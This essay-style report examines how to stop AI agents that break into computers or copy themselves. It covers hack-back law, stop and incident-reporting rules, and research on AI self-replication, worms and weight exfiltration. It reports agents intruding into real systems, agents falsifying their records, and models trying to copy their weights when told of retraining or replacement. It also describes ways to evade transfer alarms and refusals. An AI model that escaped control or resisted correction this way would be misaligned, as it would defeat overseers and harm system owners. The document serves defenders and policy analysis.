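Representative Tom Graves introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act in 2017 and again in 2019, but neither version passed. The bill would have protected some defenders from prosecution if they entered an attacker's computer to identify the attacker or disrupt the attack. They would have had to notify the FBI first and would not have been allowed to destroy other people's data.

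Agents strengthen the case for such a law in some ways. An agent can move on within hours, while the owner of an abandoned server may never answer a letter. The threat of prison is supposed to deter human intruders, but it has no effect on software. If only the victim knows about the intrusion and has the skill to end it, making the victim wait could harm everybody the agent attacks next.

The defender has to know whose machine it is entering, and in July the machine attacking Hugging Face belonged to another victim. Deleting an agent could also crash a hospital's booking system on the same server, or destroy the records needed to identify the operator. American permission would be no defence in another country, whose government might treat the entry as an attack. A company with only a few hours to respond would probably send its own agent, which could make the same kinds of mistake as the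 one it was pursuing.

The objections seem stronger, at least against letting companies decide for themselves. The removal of PlugX is a better model. The French security firm Sekoia found the way to delete it and did much of the work, but French police led the operation, so Sekoia wasn't acting on its own authority. A court could similarly let a qualified company remove an agent from listed machines under police supervision. This would be useful only if a judge were available at night and could decide within an hour or two.

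### Other countries and hosts that ignore orders

The American warrants covered only computers in the United States. The Hacker News' *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware* (2025) reports that a separate legal framework covered ten countries, where Sekoia counted up to 59,475 deletion commands sent to 5,539 addresses. Each country had to permit changes to computers on its territory.

Asking a foreign government for evidence is usually slow. A group that President Obama appointed to review surveillance found in 2013 that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. Some countries have since agreed on faster routes. Under a US–UK agreement in force since October 2022, investigators in one country can demand data directly from a company in the other. Since August 2026, an EU regulation has allowed a prosecutor in one member state to order a provider in another to hand over data within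 ten days, or eight hours in an emergency.

These routes help identify the operator but don't stop a machine. A country can also use the 24-hour contact network set up under the Budapest Convention, the main cybercrime treaty, to ask another country to preserve data immediately. A victim should ask its police to make this request early, because a host may delete a rented server's records soon after the customer leaves.

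Some hosts advertise that they ignore complaints and court orders, but governments can still act against the companies those hosts depend on. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions that made it illegal for their citizens to do business with Zservers, a Russian host that criminals used. Dutch police took 127 of its servers in Amsterdam offline the same month. A host may have its office in a country that won't help and its machines in one that will, so the hardware's location is worth checking before giving up.

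### Does a legal stop add anything?

Two legal scholars' projects from late 2026 argue that the law needs its own stop mechanism. *The Law of Stop* (4 October version) starts from the idea that a stop button is useless unless the law also settles who may press it, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts. An escalator's stop button works because the danger is visible and anyone may press it. But several companies each control part of an AI agent, and stopping one part may leave the rest running.

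The paper tests this on about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, which two language models from different developers classified under rules fixed in advance. It kept 1,213 of them and found no stop in roughly 80%. That figure may be too high, because incidents that were stopped quickly are less likely to be reported, and news stories may leave out how an incident ended. The paper also reviewed 40 laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained a binding requirement about stopping, and none fully set out how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to keep or when the system could restart.

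The paper found that a lack of technical ability was mostly what prevented agents from being stopped, whereas for financial and informational harms the obstacle was mostly a lack of legal authority. This limits what the law can do about agents. The paper therefore proposes requiring companies to maintain a means of stopping an agent at each place where it can be halted. Authorities could order emergency stops by infrastructure companies such as cloud hosts, and supervisors would have access to the evidence. The proposals would also require safeguards for cases where the stop fails.

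In November 2026, Blycha and colleagues proposed a registry that would let an operator end the authority of an agent and all its sub-agents in one step. Governments could make registration a condition of doing business.

A registry of agents' authority that every supplier had to check would fix a weakness in existing law. Suppose an online shop withdraws its agent's authority to buy stock on Monday, and on Tuesday the agent orders $2,000 of goods from a supplier that doesn't know about the withdrawal. Under ordinary American and English agency law, a business can remain bound by its representative's orders until the other side has reason to know that the authority has ended. Courts are still working out how such rules apply to software, but the shop might well have to pay. The registry would establish when the supplier had reason to know that the agent's authority had ended.

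Revoking the agent's authority wouldn't free the shop from responsibility for harm the agent had already done, or for deploying it carelessly. A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar attempt to avoid responsibility in 2024, when Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

When the technical stop has failed, whether either proposal helps depends on why it failed. A legal order is valuable if somebody can stop the agent but won't. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *The Law of Stop* recounts that Anthropic disputed the order but complied, withdrawing both models from everyone because it couldn't sort users by nationality. The company fully restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days later. A government can evidently make a provider switch off a hosted model. The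 case is also a warning, because the directive is unpublished, its legal basis is unstated, and many people with no part in the dispute lost access.

The law can still help if an agent's operator can no longer stop it but another company can. An order to a cloud host, a registry or a currency exchange gives a cautious company a reason to act and some protection if acting turns out to be a mistake. But the order has to arrive in time, and the July agents took less than 13 hours to get from one machine at Hugging Face to several clusters.

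Legal revocation does almost nothing directly if nobody can stop the program. An agent mining cryptocurrency on a hijacked computer doesn't consult a registry, and it can keep mining after its legal authority ends. The law can make it harder for the agent to buy goods or rent machines from honest companies. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside their framework among its limits, and an agent trying to escape would presumably look for them. The duty to build and maintain technical stops before they are needed is the part of these proposals most likely to help in that case.

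### Duties to report and to keep a means of stopping

Some of the laws already in force, or about to be, impose duties on AI developers before and after an incident.

| Law | When it applies | What a company must report, and how fast | Must it keep a means of stopping? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | Serious incidents within 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes |
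| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025 | Serious incidents "without undue delay" | Not expressly |
| California SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Critical safety incidents within 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Safety incidents within 72 hours | No |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that a person overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. High-risk systems include those that help to decide who gets a job or a loan. A general coding or research agent usually falls outside the category, so the requirement wouldn't cover many of the agents most likely to break into computers. The Act also doesn't explain how to stop an agent that has created accounts and started programs elsewhere.

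For the most capable general-purpose models, a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets specific deadlines for "without undue delay". Developers that have signed it should send a first report within five days of learning that a model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which it copied out its own weights. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. It is unclear how far that exemption covers an unreleased model that breaks into a real company during a test, and this matters because many of the incidents of 2026 began that way.

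California's SB 53 covers developers of the largest models, and most of its definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The July intrusion caused none of these, but it might qualify under another definition. That one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless the deception happens in a test designed to elicit it. Some of the July agents falsified their records, and their test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. But a developer could argue that the risk of catastrophe hadn't risen enough, and it would make that judgment itself when deciding whether to report. The maximum penalty is $1 million for each violation.

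New York's final version borrows much from California's but shortens the deadline to 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Developers should separately check the deadlines in Illinois's measure, SB 315.

None of the state laws in the table requires a company to be able to shut a model down. California's legislature passed such a requirement in 2024 in SB 1047, but the governor vetoed the bill. In July 2026 members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. *The Law of Stop* notes that South Korea already provides for an "emergency shutdown" of some information services.

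The reporting deadlines also run only from when the developer learns of an incident, so they don't cover the weeks in which its monitoring has missed one. OpenAI took at least 44 days to discover that its agent had got into Australia's Medicare portal, and no deadline would have applied during that time. The reports go to a government office, so an operator could meet every deadline in the table without telling the owner of the affected system. It should notify the owner when it files the report.

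## Whether agents can copy themselves to other machines

Cancelling an agent's access is much harder if the agent can first start a working copy of itself elsewhere. Several research groups have tested whether agents can do this. Headlines about their results often use the phrase "AI can now replicate itself" for very different things, and who can stop a copy depends on which of them happened.

### Hosted, open-weight and stolen-weight copies

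Suppose the online shop's agent rents a second server, copies its instructions, saved notes and harness there, and starts the harness. The second agent is a hosted copy, which sends its requests to the same hosted model as the first. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, is about agents like this, which copy their files and persona but not their weights. Hosted copies are easy to make because the files are small and almost any server can run them. They are the easiest copies to stop because the model provider can refuse their requests or the API key's owner can cancel the key.

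If an agent copies itself by installing an open-weight model on another machine, the copy doesn't need a model provider. The developer can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so defenders have to act on the new machine or its network connection.

An agent running on a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private, would have to steal those weights from the developer's servers to run a copy of the model elsewhere. The developer's best chance to stop this is before the theft, when it controls who can read the weights and how much data can leave its servers. Afterwards, it is in the same position as the developer of an open model, except that far fewer machines can run the model if it is very large.

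### Testing the steps separately

Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built the best-known set of tests, RepliBench, at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, divide replication into obtaining resources such as computing power, getting the model's weights out of the system that stores them, starting a copy on a new machine, and keeping that copy running for a long time. The researchers found that the five models they tested posed no credible threat of replicating themselves, but succeeded at many of these parts and were improving rapidly.

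One of those models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The model had ten attempts at each task and needed to succeed only once. A model that succeeds in 7% of attempts would pass about half the time under this scoring, so the score is better evidence that a model can sometimes do a step than that it can do it reliably.

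In a later round with seven models, AISI found that the best ones were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto it and keep their access. Air and colleagues cite AISI's December 2025 report, in which measured success rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. AISI doesn't seem to have published newer replication figures.

AISI doesn't claim that a model able to do each step of copying itself could complete the whole process. If an agent had a 60% chance of succeeding at each of four steps, and any failure ended the attempt, it would finish only 13% of the time. An agent that could retry failed steps would do better, so this calculation is weak evidence either way, and finding out required a test of the whole sequence.

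### Breaking into a server and installing a model

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the American group Palisade Research tested whether an agent could copy itself to another machine. They gave an agent a single prompt telling it to break into a server, find login details there, and install a working model and harness. The server ran a website the researchers had built with one flaw that was fairly easy to exploit. They counted a run as successful if the newly installed model answered requests.

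The table shows the results on the first server. The number in each Qwen name is the model's size in billions of parameters, which are the numbers that make up its weights.

| Model doing the work | Model it installed | Successes, leaving out refusals | Runs refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 77 of 124 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 0 of 25 | 1 of 26 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 of 31 (13%) | 0 of 31 |
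| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 11 of 59 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 0 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 4 of 40 |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 3 of 50 |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 | 42 of 127 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 46 of 82 |

Claude and GPT are closed models, and the agents running on them had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen instead. The 81% is therefore not a rate of self-replication. Opus 4.6 had installed a weaker agent than itself, since Qwen would have to carry out the next break-in and its success rate was 19%.

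The open Qwen models copied themselves in full. The smallest succeeded most often, but the samples are too small to conclude much from that. The true success rate could plausibly be between 22% and 47% for the 27-billion-parameter model, and between 10% and 33% for the 122-billion-parameter model.

Most of Qwen3.5-122B's failures came after it had taken full control of the server, which it did in 30 of 47 runs. It started a sub-agent to do the copying in only 15 of those runs, found the model's files in 12, and moved them across in 9. Air and colleagues say that failures after the sub-agent started typically happened because transfers timed out or the agent ran out of room for its working record, rather than because it lacked the ability. A better harness might fix both problems.

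The researchers also tested whether a copy could make another copy. In most of these runs, they saved each successful copy and restarted from it repeatedly. Excluding refusals, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 10 of 114 runs against a second server and 6 of 94 against a third. At its success rates on the three servers, an agent with one try at each would get through all three about once in a thousand attempts.

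In a separate trial, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to the United States, then Finland, then India, exploiting a different flaw each time. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes from one prompt, with no human help. If the model's 33% success rate held at every step, all three copies would succeed about 4% of the time. The trial shows that such chains are possible, but one completed chain is too little evidence to estimate how often they would work.

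The researchers made the task easier than it would usually be. The servers had no firewall, intrusion detection or limit on repeated attempts. Each website stored login details for the machine underneath it, which real websites rarely do. The prompt named the target, which always had processors powerful enough to run the model. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to real replication is probably finding reachable, vulnerable servers like these on the open internet, but they didn't test this.

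### A worm that uses its victims' processors

A computer worm is a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself. In June 2026, Guan and colleagues published results from an AI worm that ran on a small open-weight model. They built a harness specifically for the worm, whereas Palisade used general ones.

The test network had 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. The researchers had given them all weaknesses common in real companies. They ran the worm 15 times for seven days each. On average, it gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 61.8% of the network. (The paper also says that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, which looks like a slip. The 23.1 machines are 70% of the network, but 23.1 is 73.8% of 31.3, the average number of weaknesses the worm identified.) The longest chain of copies reached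 seven generations.

Most of the devices on such a network can't run a language model. When the worm took over a machine with a suitable graphics processor, it installed the model there, and copies on weaker machines sent their queries to it. Those copies were therefore a kind of hosted copy, with another victim as the provider. Guan and colleagues stress that removing any single machine would not stop the spread, which is true if the worm controls several machines that can run the model. On a network with only one or two such machines, isolating them first would leave the other copies without a model to plan their actions.

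The worm averaged about three new machines a day, though the network was small and it had few left to find. WannaCry, an ordinary worm, reached hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017, but it relied on a single flaw, so owners could protect themselves by installing one patch. The AI worm chose a method for each machine, so patching one flaw would have closed only one of its routes. It also used three flaws that became public after its model's training had ended, by reading the published warnings about them.

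The researchers didn't give the worm any means of hiding or tell it to cover its tracks. A criminal would presumably do both. But every machine on the test network had a planted weakness, which made it easier for the worm to spread there than it would be on a well-run company's network.

### Fifteen television boxes

Anthropic's study attracted more attention than either of these, and some accounts of it combine tests that its researchers kept separate. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, asked whether a copy could run on cheap household devices, which are poorly defended and cannot be switched off centrally.

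In one test, Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, had to get another small model working on unfamiliar hardware. It succeeded on eight of nine types, from a hobbyist's circuit board to a Google AI chip. This is difficult because each type needs different software and the error messages can stump experienced people. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech account of the study, reports that the success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% when each generation passed its notes to the next. An ordinary worm can't improve this way, because every copy contains only what its author put in the first.

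Zhou and Freeman tested whether cheap hardware could run a useful model by spreading Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. Together they produced 0.39 tokens a second. (A token here is a piece of text, usually a short word or part of one, not an access token.) At that speed, a reply of 1,000 tokens takes 43 minutes. If a copy had to write 100,000 tokens to set up the next one, it would need about three days. Centrum.cz gives set-up times of 28 to 51 hours for a smaller model and 71 to 150 hours for a larger one.

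Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes a test of whether AI could spread across eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud, each with a debugging connection open to anyone. GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters, directed the work and reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. GLM-5.2 was far too large to run on the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, on each one. None of the other open-weight models in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it.

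Nobody showed a small model spreading by itself, on real or simulated household devices. GLM-5.2 didn't copy itself either, and switching off its server would have stopped the spread, but not the models already installed. Critics have made similar points (The Dispute Index, *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics*, 2026), and some say the experiments don't show self-replication at all. That seems right for the eight-device test, if "self" means the model doing the work.

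Saxton (2026) notes in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that Zhou and Freeman treat the eight-device results as an upper bound because the debugging connection was open. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* quotes them as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Their main claim is a forecast that models of up to 30 billion parameters will match GLM-5.2's performance on the simplified tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. A model could reach that level and still fail on a television box whose maker had closed the debugging connection.

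The study also estimates what such a population could do. Kimwolf, a botnet made up largely of cheap TV boxes and routers, infected more than two million devices at its peak. In groups of 15, two million devices could run about 133,000 copies of a model like Gemma. At the measured speed, these copies would together write about 52,000 tokens a second. *Claude团队又搞事*, a report on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, gives 80,000, so the estimate is presumably based on slightly faster devices. Centrum.cz puts the total at no more than about 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre processors, which would be far easier to rent than two million devices would be to break into. The attraction for an agent, or for someone releasing one, would be that nobody could turn off all the copies together.

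A copy on a single household device would also be much less capable than any of the agents in the headlines. Saxton put a model with one billion parameters on the small computer that runs his lights, and gave it a list of three devices it could control. The model tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and doesn't exist.

### How large a copy is, and how long it takes to send

The size of a model's weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the space each one takes. Developers often store a parameter in 16 bits, and people who want a smaller file compress it to 4, with some loss of quality. There are 8 bits in a byte, so a trillion parameters at 4 bits each come to

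10¹² × 4 ÷ 8 = 5 × 10¹¹ bytes = 500 GB

A data-centre processor commonly has 80 GB of memory, so a model with 500 GB of weights needs at least seven processors to hold them, and some more memory to work in. The file is 4,000 gigabits, so sending it takes about 67 minutes at 1 gigabit a second, or about 11 hours at 100 megabits a second.

| Model | Size of the weights | 80 GB processors, at least | Time at 1 gigabit a second | Time at 100 megabits a second |
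|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters at 4 bits | 4 GB | 1 | 32 seconds | 5 minutes |
| 27 billion at 4 bits | 13.5 GB | 1 | 1 min 48 s | 18 minutes |
| Qwen3.5-122B, as Palisade's agents copied it | 119 GB | 2 | 16 minutes | 2 h 39 min |
| 744 billion at 4 bits | 372 GB | 5 | 50 minutes | 8 h 16 min |
| 1 trillion at 4 bits | 500 GB | 7 | 67 minutes | 11 h 7 min |

These are minimum figures. Saxton's one-billion-parameter model took up 768 MB at 4 bits rather than the 500 MB the formula gives, probably because some parts keep a higher precision. Connections also rarely run at full speed, and Palisade's agents needed 30 to 60 minutes for each copy, including installation.

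Closed weights are much easier for a developer to guard because the file is so large. Few workloads have a reason to send 500 GB outside the developer's network, and an agent that hadn't first compressed the weights from 16 bits would have to send 2,000 GB. An alarm for unusually large transfers helps, but an agent could send the file in small pieces, so the developer should also track each workload's total over days and weeks. A hard limit on the outgoing transfer rate works better still. If the machines that can read the weights could send out only 1 MB a second, sending 500 GB would take almost six days.

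The limit has to work automatically. OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop a run on 20 September, and in that time an agent could have sent the trillion-parameter file twice at 1 gigabit a second.

A thief would also need somewhere to run the model. Air and colleagues put the rent for two H100 processors at $5 to $8 an hour, so seven H100s would cost about $420 to $670 a day. An agent could steal that money or take over somebody's cluster, but either would leave another victim with a bill or a slow machine to investigate.

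A small open-weight model gives defenders much less to notice. A 13.5 GB file is no larger than many video games, and the new machine can download it from a public site. Some of Palisade's agents did this without anyone suggesting it. The download looks the same as those of the site's ordinary users, and an alarm on the operator's outgoing traffic would miss it because the file isn't sent from the operator's network.

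The receiving machine is the better place to look for a copy, although if that machine is a television box, there is usually nobody monitoring it. Air and colleagues list unusual use of graphics processors and newly started model servers among the signs of a copy, along with large transfers and network scanning. An accounting firm should be able to spot a language model running on one of its servers, but this is harder for an AI company that runs dozens of authorised ones. Searching for one fixed pattern wouldn't work, because every successful copy in Palisade's tests had a slightly different set-up. The company would need to compare the models running on its servers with a list of those it meant to run.

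### Whether agents copy themselves without being told

In the experiments so far, the researchers wanted the agent to replicate. Palisade's prompt told it to, and Guan and colleagues built a worm. These tests therefore measure whether agents can copy themselves and give no evidence about whether they are inclined to.

Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, came closer to measuring whether agents are inclined to copy themselves. They gave agents access to a cluster and a service to keep running while its capacity shrank. According to Air and colleagues, over half the models tried to replicate. The agents were allowed to manage the cluster, though, and starting extra instances is a normal way to keep a service available, so some of this may be poor administration rather than a wish to survive. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,'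 study finds*, a September 2025 paper, apparently this one, argued that the ability to copy doesn't by itself make a system dangerous, and that the system's objectives, persistence and access to tools matter far more.

Other tests gave the model a reason to copy itself elsewhere. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, then gave it an easy opportunity to take its weights. It tried to do so in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. Also in 2024, Meinke and colleagues found that some models tried to copy their weights to another server when told that they would be replaced. Both studies staged these opportunities. The studies show that a model can try to copy itself as a means to another goal without being asked, but they don't measure how often such circumstances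 would arise in ordinary use.

AISI reported that no model spontaneously tried to copy itself in its evaluations, even as the models' measured ability to do so rose. No public report seems to describe an agent copying itself to another machine unprompted outside a test. The July agents controlled whole clusters for days and left behind tools, notes and stolen keys, but apparently no copies of themselves. This is only mild evidence against a general tendency to replicate, because OpenAI was already starting tens of thousands of agents like them, so they had little need for more.

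Refusals offer only limited protection. GPT-5.4 refused more than half of Palisade's runs, while Opus 4.6, the most successful model, refused one in ten. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of its runs against the first server, none against the second and 78% against the third. Air and colleagues found that describing the task as a competition or a safety test could get around refusals. Anyone who has an open model's weights can also train it not to refuse.

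Whether an agent is inclined to copy itself matters less if a person tells it to. Someone who wants an AI worm can put the instruction to spread in its prompt, as the researchers did, and criminals and governments both have uses for one.

### How much to worry

The main reason for alarm is the trend. On the same Palisade test, success rose from 6% with Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% with Opus 4.6 nine months later, and newer models would presumably do better. The open models fail mostly at routine tasks that better software could handle, and nobody can withdraw them. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) notes that shutting down one infected computer wouldn't be enough if working copies existed elsewhere. Meanwhile, developers have loosened their own rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic has dropped autonomous replication from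 the abilities that trigger stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI now treats it as a research topic that can't delay a release.

The experiments used very easy targets, but this is less reassuring now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face's defended production systems.

The better reason for doubt is that those agents ran on closed models, whose weights stayed on OpenAI's machines. The models that have copied themselves in full are small open ones, and they did it on servers with no defences. No agent has yet shown both abilities in an experiment or incident. Tom's Hardware describes a similar gap in Anthropic's study, where only models too large to fit on the devices could complete the sequence. The outside experts Live Science consulted saw Palisade's result more as a sign of how hacking tools are developing than as an AI breaking loose.

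The doubters seem right about the present, at least for an agent acting on its own initiative. But their argument depends on the gap, which small models have been closing quickly. A criminal group with a good harness could also close part of it by choosing the targets and supplying the first few processors.

An operator investigating an intruding agent today should therefore look first for hosted copies, because they are the easiest to make and the operator can find many of them by asking its model provider which keys and addresses have been sending requests. An open-weight copy is worth searching for if the agent could reach a machine with a suitable processor. A developer should check for stolen weights whenever an agent could have read the weights file.

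A more convincing experiment would start with a small model on one compromised device and give it no larger model to consult. The model would have to find other machines itself, and those machines would have ordinary defences, including someone trying to remove the copies. If it were still spreading after a month, most of the current reasons for doubt would be gone.

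## Removing copies faster than they spread

Shutting down one copy of an agent achieves little if two more start in the meantime. A model provider can stop all the copies it hosts by refusing their requests. Copies with their own weights can't all be stopped from one place, so defenders have to disable every one, as Air and colleagues point out. Whether they succeed depends mainly on how fast the copies spread and how fast defenders shut them down.

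### A simple growth calculation

Suppose each copy starts *b* new copies a day on average. The removal time is the average time between a copy starting to run and someone shutting it down. If the removal time is 1/*d* days, a population of *N*₀ copies becomes, after *t* days,

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × *e*^((*b* − *d*)*t*)

The number of copies falls only if *b* is less than *d*, which means defenders have to shut down the average copy before it has started another one.

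If *b* = 0.5, each copy starts a new one every two days. Starting from 100 copies, about 3 remain after a week if removal takes one day (*d* = 1). If removal takes four days (*d* = 0.25), the 100 copies become about 575. These numbers are illustrative, but 0.5 isn't far-fetched. The worm that Guan and colleagues built reached about 20 machines in a week, or roughly 0.43 new copies per copy per day if it started from one. However, every machine on that network had a planted weakness, and nobody was removing copies.

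Early removal is especially valuable because a small population can die out by luck. If *b* is greater than *d*, a single copy and all its descendants still die out with probability *d*/*b*. With *b* = 0.5 and a four-day removal time, the probability is 50% for one copy, about 3% for five, and practically zero for 100. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, uses the term "self-exfiltration window" for the short period before an escaped system has spread, when it still depends on computers that defenders can identify.

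### Machines nobody can reach

Some copies will land on machines that defenders can't clean, perhaps because the host ignores every notice or the owner doesn't know the machine is infected. Let *u* be the share of new copies that land there. Even if defenders removed all the other copies instantly, each unreachable copy would still start *b* new copies a day, and a share *u* of those would be unreachable too. The population's growth rate therefore can't fall below *b* × *u*. With *b* = 0.5 and *u* = 0.1, that minimum is 0.05 a day, which doubles the population about every 14 days.

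When removal takes some time, the growth rate is

*g* = ½ × [(*b* − *d*) + √((*b* − *d*)² + 4*ubd*)]

The table uses this formula with *b* = 0.5.

| Removal time on reachable machines | Defenders can reach every machine | 10% of new copies are out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| 4 days | Doubles every 2.8 days | Doubles every 2.4 days |
| 1 day | Halves every 1.4 days | Doubles every 8.1 days |
| 6 hours | Halves every 4.8 hours | Doubles every 12.3 days |
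| 1 hour | Halves every 42 minutes | Doubles every 13.6 days |

In the last column, faster removal slows the growth but never reverses it. Defenders who can already clean most machines within a day would gain more by reaching the rest, even slowly, than by speeding up. If they removed the reachable copies almost instantly, the population would shrink as long as the average "unreachable" copy lasted less than 20 days, whether it ended through a police operation or because somebody threw away an old television box.

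### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes an endless supply of machines. In practice, *b* would fall as copies filled the suitable machines and owners patched the flaws. Few machines can run a capable model, so the limited supply might slow the spread early on.

Running copies on rented machines also costs money. Air and colleagues put the price of one data-centre processor at about $60 to $96 a day, so 575 copies using one each would cost roughly $35,000 to $55,000 a day. An agent would have to earn or steal that much, and theft on that scale would attract attention.

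Other omissions favour the agent. Some copies are harder to find than others, and defenders remove the obvious ones first. Suppose 99 of the 100 copies last a day on average, but one is well hidden, and it and its descendants last ten days on average. The expected total falls to about 15 by the fifth day, so the removal effort appears to be working. After two weeks, though, there are about 270 copies, nearly all descended from the hidden one. *Personality self-replicators* warns that this kind of evolution could make such a threat escalate quickly.

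Agents can also improve deliberately. In Anthropic's tests, each generation passed on notes to the next, which at best nearly doubled the success rate, according to Centrum.cz. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, *b* nearly doubles too, and defenders have about half as much time.

### What malware takedowns achieved

The Conficker worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows machines through a flaw that Microsoft had patched the month before. Each infected machine looked for instructions at 250 new domain names a day. A group of companies, researchers and domain registries began registering those names first so that the worm's creators couldn't use them. The creators responded with a version that generated 50,000 names a day and could pass updates directly between infected machines.

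The group largely succeeded in cutting off Conficker's creators, who eventually abandoned it. But in 2015 researchers at Delft University of Technology found that nearly a million machines were still infected, and that national clean-up campaigns had made no visible difference. Estimates of Conficker's peak vary, but if it fell from ten million machines to one million in six years, with few new infections, the average machine stayed infected for about two and a half years.

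A copy of the Conficker worm that couldn't get instructions did little harm. An AI agent with its own weights can plan without instructions, so blocking communication would interrupt cooperation between copies but leave each of them working.

Copies of a program can spread again after defenders remove them. This happened with Emotet, which criminals used to install other malware. In January 2021 police from eight countries seized its servers, and in April they used those servers to uninstall it from infected computers. This worked very well, but some of the people behind Emotet remained free, and another botnet, TrickBot, still controlled many computers. In November 2021 TrickBot began installing a new version of Emotet, and by the following March the network company Lumen had counted about 130,000 infected machines. Anyone removing an AI agent's copies also needs to know who still has the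 weights and harness, and whether they want to start again.

If defenders delete a copy of an agent but leave its way in open, another copy can take its place. A botnet takedown in 2025 shows a similar problem. American authorities charged a 22-year-old from Oregon with running the botnet and took control of it from him, but they didn't close the flaws that had let him into the devices. Jacobs (2025), in *The rise of mega botnets weaponizing hacked devices for internet-scale attacks*, reports that up to 95,000 of the devices soon joined new attacks. A rival botnet, Aisuru, captured more than a quarter of them.

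Jacobs also gives a real case for checking the growth rates. Google told a court that a botnet of Android television devices had grown from 74,000 in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2025. It therefore doubled every three or four months, far more slowly than any growing population in the table. A botnet can become enormous without spreading especially fast if people remove copies even more slowly.

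Quarantine by internet providers, which restrict infected customers' internet access until they deal with the infection, has the best measured results. A 2019 study examined its effect on Mirai, a 2016 botnet of cameras and routers that was used in an attack that made Amazon, PayPal and Twitter unavailable to many users. The study covered one medium-sized provider and included a trial with 220 infected customers, some of whom were quarantined. *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), a Russian report on Anthropic's study, overstates the result by saying that isolating infected networks cleaned up 92% of Mirai in 14 days, as if it applied beyond that provider. Among comparable customers who weren't notified, 58% to 74% of infections disappeared anyway, perhaps largely because Mirai doesn't survive a restart.

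Clearing 92% in 14 days at a constant rate means a removal time of about 5.5 days, compared with 10 to 16 days without help. That would be too slow against copies with *b* = 0.5, which defenders have to remove in less than two days. It might be fast enough for copies on cheap television boxes. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's estimate that setting up each new copy there would take 28 to 150 hours, depending mostly on the model. Quarantine would remove copies just faster than they spread if setup took 150 hours, but too slowly if it took 28.

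A copy that needs 15 boxes at once is also fragile. If cleaning any one box stopped the copy, and each box stayed infected for 5.5 days on average, the copy would last about nine hours. Even without quarantine it would last about 17 to 26 hours, but setting up the next copy of that larger model would take at least 71 hours. Such a copy couldn't spread unless it kept spare boxes and survived restarts. An agent could presumably arrange both, but the television-box test didn't show this.

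### Where the comparison with worms breaks down

Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who co-wrote a study of Mirai, thinks much of the comparison holds. He told Engadget, in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, that Mirai already ran on many types of device, but each new type required human work. An AI could automate that work, though he doesn't think Anthropic demonstrated this "in a compelling way". He expects AI to change the economics between attackers and defenders more than to create new kinds of attack.

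Bailey also doubts that a real AI botnet would copy a whole model onto every device. He thinks it might instead install a small program that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network. The botnet could then spread faster, because the program is tiny, but the machines that run the model would again be a weak point.

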